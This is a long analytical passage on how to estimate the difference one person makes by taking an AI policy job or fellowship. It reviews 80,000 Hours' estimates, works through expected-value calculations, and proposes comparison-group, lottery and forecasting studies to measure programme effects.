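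Founders Pledge, which advises donors, evaluated Horizon by interviewing several current and former fellows and some people who work in policy, without a comparison group. All the fellows it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the programme's effect on careers with confidence. It did not try to measure effects on policy.

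TechCongress makes a bolder claim about the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, listing "driving enactment" of it among its achievements. The act bans imports from China's Xinjiang region unless the importer can show they were made without forced labour. The House passed a version of it by 428 votes to 1 in December 2021, so it might well have become law without any particular fellow. But popular bills sometimes fail because nobody pushes them, so the vote alone doesn't refute the claim.

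### The lack of statistical studies

There appears to be no published movers study or natural experiment on AI policy staff. The House payroll study by Kao and Ji covers 2016 to 2022, before Congress had introduced most of its AI bills, and does not estimate effects for AI separately. It would also miss the fellows, who don't appear on the House payroll because a nonprofit pays them. The equation would attribute any bill a fellow produced to the office's paid staff or to the Representative.

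The small number of fellows is another obstacle. Suppose researchers compared how many bills 15 offices introduced in the four quarters before and the four quarters after a fellow arrived. If an office's quarterly count has a standard deviation of 8, as in the earlier example about deaths, the researchers could reliably detect only an effect of about four bills a quarter or more. Few aides add that many, and most of the fellows whom Shorr interviewed didn't work on bills.

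## Estimating the effect of a career in AI governance

There is no statistical study of AI policy staff, so career advisers rely on interviews and rough arithmetic. The most specific estimate is in 80,000 Hours' review of congressional staffing. 80,000 Hours had heard of several occasions when one staffer on an appropriations committee, which sets agencies' budgets, raised or lowered an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. A senior government employee thought that adding $100 million to great government programmes was worth about as much as moving $50 million to similarly promising programmes outside government. 80,000 Hours concluded that a staffer on a relevant committee may be able to do as much good as someone who moves tens of millions of dollars to the best programmes in the field.

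### Where the career estimates come from

For that review, 80,000 Hours spoke to someone then working for Congress, a former congressional intern, and two people in senior federal jobs, one of whom had earlier worked for Congress. It also read several books and articles, including Hagedorn's dissertation. It acknowledges that there is little evidence on what staff contribute to legislation and that its conclusions could change. A footnote lists weaknesses in the dissertation, including that Hagedorn studied personal staff, whereas 80,000 Hours thinks the best jobs are on committee and leadership staff.

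The $100 million is at best the difference between hiring a staffer and leaving her job vacant. Suppose she adds $100 million to an agency's budget and the next most likely hire would have added $80 million. Her effect is then $20 million, or $10 million at the senior employee's exchange rate. Appropriations subcommittees also work within a spending limit, so extra money for one agency usually comes out of another's budget. The gain then depends on what the other agency would have done with the money.

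80,000 Hours compares its figure with those for foundation programme officers, who it says can influence up to $10–20 million a year, and quantitative traders, who make around $10 million a year at best. But each budget change is a single event, so a staffer who achieves one in five years has moved an average of $20 million a year, about the same as a successful programme officer. Foundations can replace programme officers too, so adjusting only the staffer's figure for replacement would be unfair. The people interviewed were also recalling striking examples, which are weak evidence of how often such changes happen.

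Another approach is to divide the budget by the number of officials. According to 80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills*, the US government's $1.7 trillion of discretionary spending comes to about $700,000 for each federal employee, $142 million for each senior executive or political appointee, and $425 million for each political appointee. 80,000 Hours says these averages are probably too high. Each average also assigns the whole budget to a single group, so the same dollar counts towards an appointee, her deputy and her deputy's assistant. The averages also measure responsibility rather than influence, since an appointee makes no difference if she spends her $425 million exactly as her replacement would have.

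80,000 Hours also collected stories from officials. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it spoke to could describe a large positive effect of their work, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars. A junior civil servant in Britain determined how £250 million was spent while ministers looked only at larger sums. 80,000 Hours says it hasn't vetted the American stories and takes them mainly as evidence that officials feel influential. It also says that many civil servants it speaks to don't feel they have much influence.

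The current advice on AI contains no comparable figure. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* recommends the path to people well suited to it, for whom it "may be the best way" to have a social impact. It argues that the US government has jurisdiction over the leading AI companies and much of the chip supply chain, that busy decision-makers defer to people they trust, and that carrying out a policy well is often harder than thinking of it. It favours committee staff over personal staff and generally advises against starting in a junior civil service job, because promotion takes a long time.

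An older article, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, drew on interviews with three senior officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several outside advisers. That is a better sample than four people, but most of them worked in government or had advised it, so they have the biases that affect any study of attributed influence.

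None of this shows how an applicant would compare with the person who would otherwise get the job. 80,000 Hours comes closest to making that comparison in *US electoral politics*, which tells readers they have a good chance of being better elected officials than the people they would replace, because they probably know more about global risks. It adds that people with different priorities might disagree. The claim is harder to believe for fellowships and specialist AI jobs than for elections, because the other finalists have probably read the same articles about those risks.

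### A worked estimate

An applicant can make her own estimate by multiplying three numbers. The first is how many live decisions she would work on, meaning decisions that could still go either way when she gets to them. The second is how much she would change the probability of a good outcome in each, compared with the likeliest other candidate. The third is the share of the resulting policies that last. If she expects four live decisions, a change of 2 percentage points and a 50% chance of lasting, the result is:

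4 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.04 lasting provisions.

In other words, if 25 people took jobs like this one, there would be about one more lasting provision than if the runners-up had taken them. The result depends heavily on the second number:

| Change in probability per decision | Lasting provisions per person | People needed for one extra provision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2 points | 0.04 | 25 |
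| 10 points | 0.20 | 5 |

These inputs are illustrative. Researchers could estimate the number of live decisions more precisely fairly easily, by asking staff to keep records. Four may be too many for a one-year fellow, given that only two of the ten TechCongress fellows Shorr interviewed had used bills to influence policy.

Researchers could also narrow the estimate of the share of policies that last, because laws and rules are public. They could list every federal AI provision adopted in 2022 and 2023 and check which were still in force five years later. The record so far is mixed, since Trump revoked Biden's executive order within 15 months but the AI Safety Institute survived under another name. This check can overstate a staffer's effect, though. If Congress would have passed the same provision two years later anyway, the staffer brought it forward by two years, however long it stays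 in force.

The change in probability is much harder to estimate. The best evidence from a comparable job is probably the study of Supreme Court clerks. In legally major cases, its estimate implies that replacing one of a justice's four clerks with someone a standard deviation more conservative raises the justice's conservative vote share by a little over 1 percentage point. That covers only the influence of the clerks' politics, and persuading a judge is different from getting a clause through a committee. Still, the result suggests that a 10-point change is high for a typical adviser, although an aide whose boss lets her introduce bills unsupervised might have that much influence.

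Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose two of the four decisions are obscure, so she changes each by 4 points, but only 20% of such policies last. The other two are prominent, so she can't affect them, and 80% of those last. The averages are still 2 points and 50%, which gives 4 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.04. The correct total is 2 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.016. Estimating each decision separately and adding up the results is safer.

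The calculation also assumes that she has been offered the job. Someone deciding whether to spend two years on a policy degree should multiply the result by the chance of getting such a job afterwards. If that chance is one in four, 0.04 becomes 0.01, plus whatever she would achieve in the jobs she might get instead.

### What the calculation leaves out

The estimate counts every lasting provision as a success, but some will do harm. Suppose 30% of the provisions she brings about are mistakes, and each mistake does as much harm as a good provision does good. The net result is 0.04 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.016. If mistakes are twice as harmful, it falls to 0.04 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.004, and if three times as harmful, it is negative.

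80,000 Hours rates the risk of doing harm by accident as higher in government than in most other AI governance careers, partly because a bad law is harder to reverse than a bad think tank report. One of its examples is leading people to think that somebody is managing the risks of AI when nobody is. It also warns that officials may never find out whether a policy they worked on was beneficial. People will also disagree about whether some provisions do good or harm. If an aide helped to pass a licensing law for advanced AI, its supporters would say the aide did good, while critics who think licences entrench the largest companies would say the aide did harm.

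Even a sensible policy can stop being useful while it remains in force. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the opioid laws Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which mainly dealt with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally made fentanyl. A rule about AI could go out of date much faster.

Later jobs raise the estimate. Suppose a staffer's first job in Congress raises her chance of reaching a senior post by 10 percentage points. There, she would face 20 open decisions and change the probability of each outcome by 5 percentage points compared with the person who would otherwise have held the post. If half of the resulting policies last, this adds an expected 0.1 × 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 lasting provisions, more than the 0.04 from the first job.

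The chance of promotion is uncertain. In an early review, 80,000 Hours estimated that a random former congressional staffer had a 1 in 330 chance of being elected to Congress at some point. Its later guide to policy skills puts a staffer's chance at about 1 in 40. The earlier review says the odds would be better for staffers who want to be elected, but the eightfold difference shows how much these figures depend on which staffers are counted.

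The effect of a career also depends on its timing. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* advises people early in their careers to put skills, contacts and credentials ahead of working on AI immediately. But for people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years, it suggests shorter degrees, fellowships such as Horizon's and TechCongress's, or congressional jobs that require only a bachelor's degree. For them, a senior post in ten years may add very little.

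The estimate also needs to include bad policies that she prevents. If she reduces the chance of a harmful clause from 30% to 28%, that counts the same as any other 2-point change. People forget these cases because nothing happened. The calculation differs mainly in how long the result lasts, because the clause's supporters can try again next year and she may have left by then.

Frances Kelsey joined the US Food and Drug Administration in 1960 and, a month later, received her first drug to review, thalidomide. As 80,000 Hours recounts, she insisted on more testing despite pressure from the manufacturer. More than 10,000 children around the world were born with defects caused by the drug, but only 17 of them in the United States. Another reviewer might well have approved it. However, many of the countries that allowed thalidomide had weaker drug laws, so some of the credit belongs to the legal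 power of her post.

### Betting on rare large effects

Cases like Kelsey's could matter more than all the ordinary ones together. Suppose 99 of every 100 policy staff each add 0.01 lasting provisions, and the hundredth does something equivalent to adding three. The average is still about 0.04, but three-quarters of it comes from one person. An applicant who asked typical staffers about their work would hear that it achieved very little.

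In a reply to *How high impact are UK policy career paths?*, a British civil servant guessed that about 1% of civil servants in policy-related jobs, and perhaps 10% of those involved in effective altruism, do more good than they would by giving £30,000 a year to highly effective charities. The civil servant expected much of the value to come from a few jobs and events. The House payroll study gives some support to the idea of such a long tail, though its count of exceptional aides depends on the distribution that Kao and Ji assumed.

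The argument for betting on a large effect is that someone who wants to do as much good as possible should care about the average of all possible results, including unlikely ones. An applicant who prefers a surer but smaller effect is, understandably, putting her own satisfaction ahead of the good she could expect to do for others. The risk is also much smaller for a group. If each of 100 aides independently has a 1% chance of a very large success, a foundation that funds all 100 has a 63% chance of at least one such success.

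Nobody knows the true chance of a large success. If it is 0.1% rather than 1%, the average falls from 0.04 to about 0.013. Experience won't reveal the true chance quickly, because even if it is 1%, 37% of groups of 100 aides would have no large success. People tend to estimate the chance from stories about Kelsey or PEPFAR, which became famous because they succeeded.

An uncertain chance still counts in favor of the bet. Someone who thinks 1% and 0.1% are equally likely should use the midpoint, 0.55%, which gives an average of about 0.026. This works only if the person chooses the range honestly, and someone who wants the job can easily leave out the possibility that the chance is one in 100,000.

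Two other objections seem stronger. The first is that an official with enough influence to cause a very large success can probably also cause a very large failure, such as a rule that stops companies from fixing a dangerous fault, so an estimate that counts only the large successes will overstate the average effect. The second is that large outcomes often come from the post rather than the person in it. If any competent person in the same job during a crisis would have taken the opportunity, the size of the outcome is no evidence of how much difference it made to have this official instead of her replacement.

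It is also hard to choose a job on this basis. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* says that big wins are hard to predict and depend on relationships, and recommends building a broad network. That advice is reasonable for somebody already committed to policy, but the unpredictability means that an applicant can rarely name the decision her large effect would depend on. The job looks like a better bet if she can name that decision and explain why the other finalists would handle it differently.

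### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

Researchers could readily get better evidence on careers, at least on whether programmes change what people do. The best example so far is *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), which studied 17 cohorts of applicants to four US fellowships that place people in government, none of which specialises in AI. It compared fellows with finalists who didn't get an offer or a placement, using public career profiles to follow people for up to nine years after they applied.

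Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap narrowed over time but was still there eight years after the fellowship began. Finalists were more likely to go into universities, consulting, law or other private work.

This difference-in-differences estimate would be too high if selectors favoured people whose interest in government was already growing. Even so, it is much better evidence than a placement rate, because 57% of the finalists who didn't become fellows also worked in government at some point afterwards. Horizon reports that all its early fellows stayed in policy or public service, but that figure would be more informative if it could be compared with the same figure for Horizon's unsuccessful finalists.

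No AI programme appears to have published results for a comparison group. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including Horizon's, and found none that had. Yet all 17 score applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they could use rejected applicants as a comparison group. Only two programmes gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims.

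Thomas-Walters proposes using applicants' scores in a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. If a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 80, applicants who scored 81 and 79 are probably about equally able, so the programme likely caused any sudden jump in outcomes at 80. She suggests measuring whether each person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which researchers can usually find out without a survey.

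The main difficulty is that cohorts are small. In a study of 100 fellows and 100 near-misses, where about half of the near-misses end up in government, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points. An effect as large as the one Linos and colleagues found would therefore be easy to detect. Adding more rejected applicants helps a little. GovAI, a research organisation that also runs a fellowship, reports nearly 20,000 applications a year for just over 100 places. Comparing 100 fellows with 1,000 rejected applicants would reduce the detectable difference to about 15 points, but lower-ranked applicants resemble fellows much less than near-misses do.

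Measuring effects on policy would require far more people. If 4% of applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship and 8% of fellows eventually secured a lasting provision, researchers would need about 550 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Horizon would take almost 16 years to reach 550 fellows at 35 a year.

The design also estimates the effect only for fellows who barely got in. If most of a programme's value comes from its two or three best people, a comparison at the cutoff will miss it, because no similar applicants were rejected.

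Finally, Thomas-Walters points out that even if a person wouldn't have got the job without the programme, the employer might have found somebody equally good. To study this, researchers would have to follow the offices. If more offices want fellows than a programme can supply, researchers could compare the offices that got one with those that narrowly missed out, and ask whom the second group hired instead.

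### Drawing lots

A lottery would give more convincing evidence than a cutoff. Suppose a programme has 20 places, is sure about ten applicants, and can't choose between the next 20. It could accept the ten and draw lots for the other places. Any later difference between the ten winners and the ten losers would then be due to the programme or to luck, and pooling several years would reduce the role of luck.

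Governments can run trials like this. *Helping the UK Civil Service with impact and evaluation insights*, by the consultancy ICF, describes a pilot randomised trial of a digital skills course for British civil servants. ICF says it was the first such trial of any Civil Service training course. More than 150 people took part, and 73% answered the follow-up survey.

In a discussion of the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, objected to randomising a round of admissions. He argued that AI may reach human-level generality within a few years, so accepting slightly weaker fellows could do harm, and that volunteer mentors want to choose whom they work with. The first argument is weaker if the lottery covers only applicants whom the selectors can't rank. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and initially rated the two who turned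 out strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The second argument is harder to answer for policy fellowships, because offices will want to choose their own staff. A programme could avoid this problem by drawing lots for places in the training course, before fellows approach offices. The results would then show the effect of admission on everyone admitted, including those who failed to find a host.

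### Forecasts, logs and opponents

To estimate influence on particular decisions, researchers need to know what people expected before the outcome. Suppose outside forecasters give each of 20 provisions a 20% chance of passing, before any office assigns an aide to them. If seven pass instead of the expected four, the aides may have helped, but at least seven would pass by luck about 9% of the time even if the provisions were independent. Researchers should also collect forecasts for provisions that no aide worked on, in case the forecasters are too pessimistic about everything.

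If the forecasters know who will be working on a provision, their estimates already include that person's influence. It would then help to also ask them for the chance of success if a named colleague took over. Nobody can check that second forecast against an outcome, because only one of the two people does the work. But an office with two equally suitable aides could occasionally toss a coin to decide who gets a provision, and over many tosses it could test the forecasts for both.

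The aide could keep a dated work log, spending ten minutes a week writing down what she recommended, to whom, what she expected to happen otherwise, and which of last month's efforts had failed. If a clause passes a year later, an entry from before the senator changed his mind is much better evidence of what she did than her memory. The entry doesn't prove that she changed his mind, and she may write to impress if she knows that a funder will read the log.

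Interviews with opponents are a useful check on both. A lobbyist who fought the clause has little reason to flatter the aide who wrote it, and may know which argument his side couldn't answer. But he may also exaggerate her skill to explain the defeat to his clients.

### Practical obstacles

Confidentiality limits all of these methods. Officials can't put classified discussions in a private log, and agencies may have to release work records under freedom of information law. That law doesn't cover Congress, but a leaked file in which an aide explains how she changed a senator's mind could still badly embarrass him. Few Senate offices would agree to such a log while the senator is still serving. Offices might agree to a sealed log that researchers could open after he leaves, or to one that records only dates and a code for each provision.

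Applicants have a claim to privacy too. Thomas-Walters says that because they gave programmes their details to apply, a programme needs either their fresh consent or a documented legal justification before using old scores for research. She recommends adding a consent box to future application forms. In a cohort of only 15 fellows, even anonymous results can identify someone, for example if a report gives separate figures for the two who worked for Republican senators. Pooling data across cohorts and programmes would protect privacy better and make the estimates more precise.

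Programmes have little reason to organise a study of their influence themselves, since a weak result could cost them their funding and most donors already accept a placement rate as evidence of impact. A large funder could instead pay for one study across several programmes, and publish the outcome measures and analysis plan before anyone looks at the data.
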